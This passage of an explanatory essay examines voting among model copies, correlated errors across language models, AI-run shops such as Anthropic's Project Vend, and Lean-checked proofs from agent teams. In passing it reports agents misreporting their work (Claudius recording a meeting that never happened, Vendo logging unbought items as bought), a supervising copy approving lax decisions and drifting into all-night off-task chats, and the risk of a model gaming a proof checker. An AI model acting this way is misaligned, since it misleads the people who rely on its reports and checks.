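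Several copies answer each step, and the voting continues until one answer leads every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

This is because every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead has a counterpart, with right and wrong swapped, in which the wrong answer wins by k. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its counterpart, however long it is, so those are also the odds that the right answer wins. At 99 per cent accuracy, a single vote has odds of 99 to 1. Requiring a lead of three raises them to 99³, or 970,299, to 1.

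A faultless run requires the right answer to win at every step, so its probability is the formula's result multiplied by itself 1,048,575 times:

| Lead required (k) | Expected number of wrong steps | Chance of a faultless run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.011 | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes only about 4.1 votes per step on average, because the copies usually agree. Raising the required lead by one vote divides the number of wrong steps by about 99, so a task 99 times as long would need a lead of five for the same reliability.

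These figures depend on keeping the steps small. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, a call asked for 1,000 moves would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts. The wrong attempts would differ in so many ways that it would take a very long time to get two matching answers in a vote.

MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and requests another. Short replies were wrong about once in 1,000 times, but replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about once in ten. In one long reply, the model treated a disk that lay under another one as movable. It listed three legal moves where the strategy guarantees only one, and kept contradicting itself until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Repairing badly formatted replies would have let more confused answers like this into the vote.

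### The million-step run

For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, fairly cheap OpenAI model, and required a lead of three votes. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. If the model errs on one step in 1,000, the formula predicts a 99.9 per cent chance of this result.

That prediction assumes that copies make their mistakes independently. Meyerson and colleagues had tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. If errors were independent, the first two votes in the full run should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. They were both wrong on many more when the researchers kept the long and badly formatted replies, and discarding those replies removed only some of the excess.

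Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The third peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2, listed from bottom to top. Some copies read the list backwards, took disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto the peg, which was illegal because the top disk was actually disk 2. Some of these copies then wrote disk 13 at the beginning of the list, and others wrote it at the end. MAKER compares complete answers, so it split the wrong votes between two answers. The right answer eventually won, and it stayed ahead when the researchers drew more votes.

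MAKER's program checked that each reply contained all 20 disks exactly once, but not that the disks on each peg were in order of size. Both wrong answers had disks out of order, so checking the order would have settled this step without a long vote. This is an outside check because it doesn't depend on how many copies agree.

### One misleading step in ten thousand

MAKER meets Christiano's conditions unusually well. Each step has one right answer, and a program can check whether two answers match. The copies come from the same model, so their abilities are equal. The next copy needs only the disk positions, the previous move and the fixed strategy, so no private plan can get lost. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to test whether models could carry out a plan, not devise one.

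The task also had few or no steps on which the model was clearly more likely to give a wrong answer than the right one. On such steps, requiring a larger lead in the vote makes an error more likely. Suppose that one step in 10,000 were like that, and that each vote on it was right only 40 per cent of the time. The whole task would contain about 105 of these steps, and with a single vote per step, about 63 of them would go wrong. That number would rise to 81 if the winning answer needed a lead of three votes, 88 with a lead of four and 103 with a lead of ten.

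The trial on 10,000 steps could easily have missed this problem. If one step in 10,000 is misleading, a random sample of 10,000 steps contains no misleading ones about 37 per cent of the time. The operator of a real task may have no better test, because the trial required already knowing the right answer to every step.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of a situation in which each voter is right less than half the time. If shared influences make the voters less accurate but never push their accuracy below half, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly. The limit therefore depends on how often copies are misled together, which researchers have begun to measure.

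Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found misleading steps in a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, n red pieces and n blue pieces face each other in a row with one empty space between them, and have to change sides by sliding forward or jumping over a piece of the other colour. Pushkin and Abbé kept most of MAKER's advantages. They supplied a strategy, gave each call the full board and one move to make, and required a lead of three votes. GPT-5.2 solved these shares of the puzzles:

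| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One-move calls with voting | LEAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, success didn't fall steadily as the puzzle grew. The model got most moves right almost every time, but with 15 pieces of each colour, there were a few moves it got wrong more than half the time. Just one such move makes failure likely, however easy the rest are.

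Most of the errors came from copying long rows of identical pieces. GPT-5.2 tended to add a piece, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, tended to drop one. Pushkin and Abbé think it is unclear whether MAKER's method of discarding suspicious replies would catch systematic errors, but a program could catch these ones by counting the pieces, as MAKER's program did with the disks.

Their own remedy, called LEAD, gives the copies a little more context. Several copies first answer a step in isolation, and if they all agree, the system accepts the answer. If they don't, new copies write out the next eight moves, some starting from the present board and some from the board one move earlier. The system rejects any sequence from the earlier board that contradicts the move already made, then holds a vote on the disputed move. A model that often fails at a hard move when it starts there may get it right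 when it starts from an earlier position. The plotter on the Palau similarly compared a new fix with the position predicted from the last one, but the new bearings came from landmarks rather than from the same navigator's reasoning.

LEAD therefore works partly by restoring some memory of the task. When Pushkin and Abbé removed the sequences that began one move earlier, o4-mini's success with 13 pieces of each colour fell from 76 per cent to zero. Because of the extra context, GPT-5.2 used about 7.8 million tokens per solution with 15 pieces of each colour, compared with 1.4 million for voting alone. The isolated copies also sometimes agreed unanimously on a wrong move. With 17 pieces of each colour, this happened so often that the researchers raised the number of initial votes to 70, which made it likely that at least one copy would disagree and trigger the closer check.

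### Voting outside puzzles

Other work from 2026 tries voting on tasks that lack some of MAKER's advantages, but none of it reports a run comparable to MAKER's million moves. Meyerson and colleagues had already tried a version of MAKER that has to find its own way to split up a multiplication. Some calls propose ways to split the problem in two and combine the results, others vote on the proposals, and each part may be split again, much as in Ought's tree for 351 × 5019. With enough votes, the system always multiplied five-digit numbers correctly and reached 95 per cent accuracy on six-digit numbers. But most problems, unlike multiplication, have no well-known way to split them.

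Dividing a task well can matter more than voting. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) cite a study in which six automatic systems for organising model calls failed on a task with a lot of context, while a division designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. In almost all of the study's tests, a simple vote among complete answers beat the automatic systems, often at less than a tenth of the cost.

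Some designers assume that errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes voting for business workflows, justifies this assumption by using different random seeds and temperatures (temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's replies vary). But *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that in contest mathematics, a model given the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes whatever the seed. Telling each voter to use a different strategy, such as trying small cases or working backwards, did not solve the problem.

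When a vote picks the wrong answer, the right one is often not among the candidates. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models each answered 150 questions 16 times. The most common answer was right in 78.4 per cent of cases. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 in only 43 per cent of cases, so even a perfect judge choosing among them could not have corrected most of the failures.

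Voting can also raise the average score while reducing the chance of a right answer on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models to 198 difficult science questions. The stronger model's average accuracy rose from 34.2 per cent for a single answer to 36.9 per cent for the vote, yet voting reduced the chance of a right answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions, and on 65.7 per cent for the weaker model. Single answers from both models were usually wrong (the weaker model's were right only 27.3 per cent of the time), so voting's basic requirement often failed. Even on the questions where the weaker model's answers agreed most, the majority was right only 28.6 per cent of the time, and Bahuguna found no explanation for this. Larger models get far more of these questions right, but they too will favour a wrong answer on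 some.

Many tasks also have no short, complete description like the positions of 20 disks. Anchan and Sen studied a model that reconciles a financial ledger, in which some entries depend on much earlier ones. A single long call makes more mistakes as its context fills up, while a series of fresh calls loses information each time one call summarises its work for the next. They measured the two effects separately and predicted that fresh calls of five steps each would do better on ledgers of more than about ten steps. The fresh calls did do better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the prediction. The study covered one task and one model, and it tested dividing the work, not voting on it. But it suggests that one step per call is not always best, because each extra summary can lose information that later votes won't recover.

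In open-ended work, it may be unclear which votes to count together. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that two summaries or programs can mean the same thing in different words, so an exact comparison would miss the agreement. Its method compares numerical representations of the answers. This addresses Christiano's worry about 99 good answers that don't match one another, but the largest group may still share a mistake. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) replaces the vote with a model that examines the candidate answers, so a right answer can win even if only one copy gives it. The improvement depends on a checker more capable than the model that wrote the answers, like the senior sailor who checks a beginner's work.

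The formula for a faultless run also assumes that errors in one step don't affect the next. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined software engineering, computer use and scientific work in runs of 20 to 200 steps. It found that one wrong step made the next about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Software engineering agents usually didn't notice their own mistakes but recovered because feedback from the environment revealed the errors. Computer-use agents often noticed that something had gone wrong, but without such feedback they stayed stuck.

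## Copies of one model as forecasters and as shop managers

A vote among copies helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. Crew members already differ because they trained at different times and see the ship or aircraft from different places. Copies of one model start with the same weights, so a designer who wants them to differ has to give them different instructions, tools or information. The easiest difference to add is a job title, which takes only a sentence in the prompt.

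### Ten copies in a prediction market

In a prediction market, people buy shares in possible answers, and each share in the right answer pays a dollar. The price of a share serves as the group's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes such a market whose traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Each trial had 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each question had one right and one wrong answer.

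Every copy started with $100. It saw the current price, chose an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence was higher than the price, it spent a fraction of its money equal to the difference. For example, a copy that was 90 per cent confident when the price was 50 cents would spend $40. That would raise the price to about 66 cents, which the next copy would see before choosing.

The market's favoured answer was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one copy working alone. The margins of error overlap, so the market may not have been worse, but ten copies were no better than one. If each copy had been right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of the ten would have been right about 90 per cent of the time.

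The mistakes were far from independent. The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.70, where 1 would mean that they always missed the same questions and 0 that their mistakes were unrelated. If each copy is wrong 30 per cent of the time, then whenever one copy is wrong, the chance that another is wrong too is

0.30 + 0.70 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.79

The copies could see the market price, which might have led them to agree. But when Begin and colleagues ran copies of the same model separately, the correlation was still about 0.6.

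### How much ten copies are worth

Suppose N forecasters each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ. The error of their average then has the variance

(Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N² = σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The first term comes from the forecasters' individual errors. The second comes from the pairs, and it disappears if the errors are independent. An average of M independent forecasters has a variance of σ²/M, so the correlated group is worth as much as M independent forecasters when

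M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

M is the effective number of forecasters. For ten copies with a correlation ρ of 0.70, it is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. As the number of copies N grows, M approaches 1/ρ, or 1.43 here, so a thousand copies would be worth hardly more than ten.

The formula's prediction held up well, even though the formula describes an average rather than a market or a vote, and real pairs don't all have the same correlation. With 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies, the market's accuracy stayed between 66.0 and 69.6 per cent.

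### Roles, other models and preference training

Begin and colleagues then tried to make the forecasters less alike. In one test, they gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert. They also compared four small models from different developers. The last two columns show what the formula implies for each correlation:

| Forecasters | Error correlation | Worth of ten forecasters | Limit for any number |
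| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies with the same role | 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Copies with different roles | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Different models | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The value in the first row is lower than the earlier figure of 0.70 because that figure comes from markets in which some other traders had instructions to bet against the truth. The assigned roles clearly changed the copies' answers. Accuracy rose from 70.4 to 73.2 per cent, but each figure has a margin of error of more than five points, so the roles may not have made the group more accurate.

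Making copies differ is easy if accuracy doesn't matter. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the answers more random and reduced the correlation to 0.21, but each copy was then right only 61.9 per cent of the time. A role is useful if it leads a copy to find something the others missed, which a lower correlation alone doesn't show.

The training that makes models helpful also seems to make copies more alike. One common method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Begin and colleagues compared versions of an open model, Tulu 3, before and after this step. The correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger version's accuracy also rose, from 67.9 to 78.1 per cent, so skipping this training to keep the copies more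 independent would probably do more harm than good. Some of the increase in correlation may reflect more consistent answers, since copies of a model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly correlated however accurate it was.

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none went beyond 70 billion. TruthfulQA may also exaggerate the correlation, because its wrong answers are misconceptions that any model could have learned from the same text.

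### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from several companies helps less than it would if they made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in pairs, looking at the questions both models got wrong. On one multiple-choice test, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another test, usually with ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection between them, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed.

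Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models make fewer errors, but a larger share of them coincide, even when different companies made the models. Shared errors also affect models that check other models' work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the rest, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

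In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Theodor Spiro found a similar pattern in forecasts of real events. Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from three companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro says the correlation between people's errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

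The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Spiro measures an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so the same outcome enters every forecaster's error. If two people put every question near 50 per cent, with independent random variations of about 10 points, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.96, even though they shared no mistaken belief about any particular event. Spiro's human figures also come from an earlier publication, not from the same 568 questions. But the models, which received only each question's title and background, did miss something that people knew. Their average squared error was between 0.161 and 0.183, about twice the Metaculus community's 0.084.

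### Hard questions or shared flaws?

One member of Kim's team, Nikhil Garg, later helped write a critique of such measurements, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Its main point is that models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models get the same 70 questions out of 100 right and the same 30 wrong. If all the questions were equally hard and the models were independent, both would be right or both wrong on

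0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the questions. They actually do so on all of them, which looks like strong evidence of a shared flaw. But if 70 of the questions were easy and 30 were practically impossible, any two models of this ability would show the same pattern.

Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the two multiple-choice tests Kim's team used and accounted for differences in question difficulty. Most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

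That is not conclusive, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate the questions' difficulty from the models' own answers. A question therefore looks hard if every model has learned the same misconception about it. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed independent of one another, but the excess agreement appeared as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain any pattern of agreement. In one test, they could not tell whether the models were independent or so similar that the method could not detect their dependence.

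Both causes have the same effect on a vote. In the example with 100 questions, adding more models of the same kind would still leave 30 wrong answers, just as a second bearing taker can't correct an error in a shared compass. The remedy depends on the cause. A model with different training may lack a particular misconception, but a question that is hard for everyone needs new information.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Pushkin and Abbé's puzzle experiments used a more recent model, GPT-5.2, and its copies sometimes all chose the same wrong move. The pattern that Kim's team found among accurate models suggests shared errors will persist as models improve, but it comes from older models answering multiple-choice questions.

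### One model in charge of a shop

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tried giving copies of a model different jobs in a months-long task. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where a model decides what to stock and how much to charge. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built the software and kept the shelves full.

In the first phase, in spring 2025, one instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic called Claudius, ran the shop alone. It could search the web, message customers, change prices and ask people to restock the fridge. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for its context.

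The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius turned down a customer who offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It bought many of them and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

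Claudius also had trouble learning from its mistakes. An employee asked why it offered staff a 25 per cent discount when almost all of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Its written memory was not always reliable either. At the end of March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It later recorded in its notes a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, but that meeting never took place. Like the relay programmers' bug, an invented meeting in the notes can mislead later calls.

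### A chief executive with the same weights

Anthropic changed many things at once for the second phase. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave it software for tracking customers and orders, a proper web browser, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before placing an order. A person still had to approve purchases, because Claudius had no way to pay for them.

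Claudius also got a boss, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, which was another instance of the same model. Cash set goals, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report its progress. In one message, Cash said that it had to approve all financial decisions and banned prices with a margin below 50 per cent.

Cash's role was meant to stop discounts and free items. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also doubled the number of store credits and tripled the number of refunds, which give up all the income from a sale, whereas discounts give up only part of it.

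Cash was not a very careful supervisor. In the message about margins, it also reported sales so far of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, and gave the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. On some nights the two instances stopped discussing business and sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

One proposed deal shows the weakness of this arrangement. An employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash enthusiastically suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, and Claudius raised no objection. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. A human manager might not have known about the law either, but a second person might have, as this employee did, whereas Cash and Claudius had the same training.

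Anthropic concluded that Cash had not helped much and might have done harm, and that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both were the same model. Even so, weeks at a loss became rare in the second phase, and the business expanded to New York and London. Better models and tools probably account for much of this improvement. Customers had also tired of pressing for discounts, which made the test easier as it went on.

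Forcing Claudius to follow a procedure was among the most effective changes. Before replying to a request for a new product, it had to look up the price and delivery time. The prompt requiring this did more than remind Claudius to be careful, because each quote now started from a figure on a supplier's website instead of a guess. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic.

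Another new agent, Clothius, had its own tools for designing and ordering T-shirts, hats and other branded products. Many made a profit, and Anthropic considered Clothius a more successful addition than Cash, partly because the division of work was clear. Claudius could concentrate on food and drink while Clothius handled printing. Staff also liked branded goods, so the profit doesn't measure the value of separate roles.

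### Later shops

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions of the system in their newsroom. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its other stock.

The office shop improved over time. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that the machine at Anthropic's headquarters was still running, and that OpenAI and xAI also had Andon Labs machines in their offices. According to Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thought by June 2026 that people could not do much better. Petersson's company sells this kind of system, but he also acknowledged that its agents did best in simple businesses and that many simultaneous requests could overwhelm them.

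In a trial at Fortune magazine, about 25 journalists asked an agent called Vendo to obtain supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. But it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived just in time.

Andon Labs has also opened a larger shop in San Francisco, where a Claude-based agent called Luna manages human staff. In August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. By September, Luna's initial $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

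The most recent test used some of the strongest models available. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, copies of three models started 15 online businesses, five for each model. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that each business had $1,000, a bank account and no human help, and could create further agents to do parts of the work. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026, and after 77 hours all of them had lost money:

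| Model | Sales by all five businesses | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All five copies of GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing, and they spent an average of only $65 each on advertising. Their failures are weak evidence that copies share a business style as well as factual errors, because two-thirds of the 15 businesses made no sales. Three days is also very little time for a new business to find customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500.

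### What a job title adds

Assigning a role to a copy can change what it does. The forecasters with assigned roles made mistakes that were less alike, and Cash approved fewer discounts than Claudius had given when it worked alone. But a role doesn't give a copy knowledge that the others lack, and it may not lead the copy to judge the same facts differently. When Begin and colleagues had a single model review and revise its own answers for three rounds, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 76.4 to 67.2 per cent.

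On the McCain, the roles failed because the controls no longer matched them. Cash, by contrast, had all the authority its role required, but its decisions showed the same eagerness to please as those of the agent it supervised. Anthropic suspects that this eagerness came from training the models to be helpful. Stricter prompts reduced the unwise discounts and the all-night conversations, but someone has to notice a fault before they can write an instruction against it.

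Access to different information seems more dependable. In the second phase, Claudius could see what its stock cost, and the required search gave it prices it had not made up. A program could also block any sale below the recorded cost unless a person approved it. Customers would then find it much harder to persuade the shop to sell at a loss, even without a chief executive. The block would not help with decisions like the onion contract, where nobody had recorded the relevant fact in advance.

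Anthropic has not tested whether a manager with different training would do better in the shop. It could give Cash's job, tools and instructions to another company's model and compare the two managers on the same requests. The work on shared errors suggests that the new manager would catch some of Claudius's mistakes and repeat others. Anthropic could also keep the current model as manager but show it only the accounts and supplier prices, not the customers' arguments for a discount.

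The staff of the San Francisco shop already catch some mistakes that another copy of Luna might miss. Luna sees the shop through photographs, and it has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up. Another copy might well make the same mistake from the same photograph, but Carson can see that the cover is part of the floor.

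## Agent teams whose proofs are checked by machine

Felix Carson can correct Luna because he sees the shop floor for himself. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can test a model's work just as independently. In September 2026, OpenAI used one to confirm a proof that about 10,000 model instances, or agents, had found together. The proof is correct even though the agents had no bodies, had nothing to lose, and probably shared many blind spots, since they all ran on versions of one model.

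The proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to predict how air, water and blood flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The question carries a $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine. The agents proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can form a shrinking vortex that spins ever faster until its speed becomes unlimited, while its total energy stays finite.

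### How the team worked

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an effort that began on 1 September. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups, let them send messages within each group, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

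Nearly 100 agents first took roughly 50 hours to solve an easier problem, about equations that leave out the fluid's viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group for new prompts. The group that succeeded had received this kind of guidance, and had its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, the language of a widely used proof checker, and verify it.

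OpenAI does not say how the agents within a group divided the work, whether any had special roles, what they stored besides their messages, or how much each agent remembered. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. If 10,000 agents had produced all of it, each would have written about 13 million tokens, nearly 50 times what GPT-5 could take in at once. The newer model may be able to take in more, but each agent probably still relied on notes or summaries, unless fresh agents kept taking over. Partway through, OpenAI also switched the agents to a newly trained version of the model, so whatever they carried across the switch must have been stored outside the model's weights.

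OpenAI's account mentions Lean only after the agents had their proof, but the agents could run code, so they may have used Lean or another checker earlier. Whether they did affects what the case shows about teams of models. If Lean came only at the end, the agents controlled their errors for 88 hours by other means. Much of the credit may belong to the checker if they used it throughout.

### What Lean accepts

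Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one whose every step someone, in practice a computer, has checked down to the basic rules of logic. These four lines show how this works in Lean:

```
theorem a : 2 + 2 = 4 := by rfl                -- accepted
theorem b : 2 + 2 = 5 := by rfl                -- rejected
theorem c (h : 1 = 2) : 2 + 2 = 5 := by omega  -- accepted
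theorem d : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry              -- accepted with a warning
```

Each line states a theorem and gives its proof after the word "by". The command `rfl` makes Lean work out both sides and compare them, which succeeds for theorem a and fails for theorem b. Theorem c assumes that 1 equals 2, and its proof uses a built-in arithmetic tool called `omega`. Lean is right to accept this proof because anything follows from a false assumption. In theorem d, `sorry` stands for a missing proof. As Abramov (2025) explains in *The Math Is Haunted*, `sorry` closes any goal, so anyone who relies on Lean code has to make sure that no `sorry` is left in it.

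Lean checks a proof the same way whether a professor, a student or a model wrote it. A small core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof, so a mistake in a tool like `omega` does no harm if the kernel works. People can also export proofs and check them independently, according to *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by Lean's creator. This is useful because Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. A second checker would catch such a proof unless it had the same fault.

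Strict checking also makes it easier to work with strangers. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura compares a mathematician who uses Lean to a manager who plans a project while people around the world "fill the holes". The mathematician can state the intermediate results, mark each missing proof with `sorry`, and let others prove them separately. A mathematician can use a stranger's result without reading its proof, whereas the relay programmers had to understand or trust the code they inherited. The difficult part is choosing intermediate results that are true and useful.

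With a checker such as Lean, the agents don't need to be right very often. One valid proof is enough, even if only one agent in 10,000 finds it, whereas a correct answer that rare would lose a vote.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI usually gave one prompt to a single agent rather than using a team.

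*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 234 problems, which is 6 per cent of those tried. Such a low success rate does little harm if someone can reliably separate the valid proofs from the rest. But only about 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

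OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were more errors to find.

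None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that Lean kept such errors out of the other papers. All three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and since about 55 per cent of the papers had no Lean code, a mistake in a random paper would probably be in one of those. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, including one with the wrong sign.

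It is unclear how the error was found. A reader may have spotted it, or someone may have got stuck trying to write the argument in Lean.

Papers that build on one another can spread a mistake much as a tree of calls does. One of the October papers proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other papers from the same release, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed either. Lean would make such a dependency visible, because the author would have to prove the borrowed results, state them as assumptions or mark them with `sorry`.

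### Did they prove the right statement?

A valid formal proof can still be about the wrong thing. De Moura's talk includes a theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. Its definition calls n odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, and the proof rests on this calculation:

(2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

If someone mistypes the definition of odd as n = 2k, the square is 2(2k²), which also fits the mistyped definition, so Lean would accept a suitable proof. The theorem would be about even numbers despite having "odd" in its name. A simple way to catch the mistake is to try to prove in Lean that 3 is odd, which is impossible under the wrong definition.

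Some of the October papers are fairly safe from this problem. One shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. Its Lean statement leaves little room for a hidden mistake because, as Leech and colleagues point out, it is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library.

In other cases, the code proves less than the paper. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from the Xena post on 290 of OpenAI's theorems that come with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Readers could easily assume that the code covered every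 main result, though OpenAI had never said so.

Xena recommends testing any AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that in many cases nobody had systematically tested the October code. A model rewarded for passing the checker may learn to pass without proving what its users wanted. Lean can't detect this if the theorem it receives is valid.

People can also read too much into a correct statement. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem concerns a fluid under an outside force. The official prize problem allows this, but the theorem doesn't show that a fluid can break down without such a force. It also doesn't predict that real water will move infinitely fast, which Scientific American notes is impossible. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real fluids consist of molecules, so the proof reveals a limit of the equations. Lean doesn't check whether real fluids obey them.

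### A proof checker compared with a landmark

Lean rejects an invalid step even if ten thousand agents agree on it, just as a crew's confidence can't change where a lighthouse is. A persuasive but invalid argument therefore can't reach the top, as it might in a large tree of calls without a checker. Lean is also more exact than a bearing. A navigator has to decide how large a triangle to accept where three bearings cross, while a single wrong sign can make a whole proof fail.

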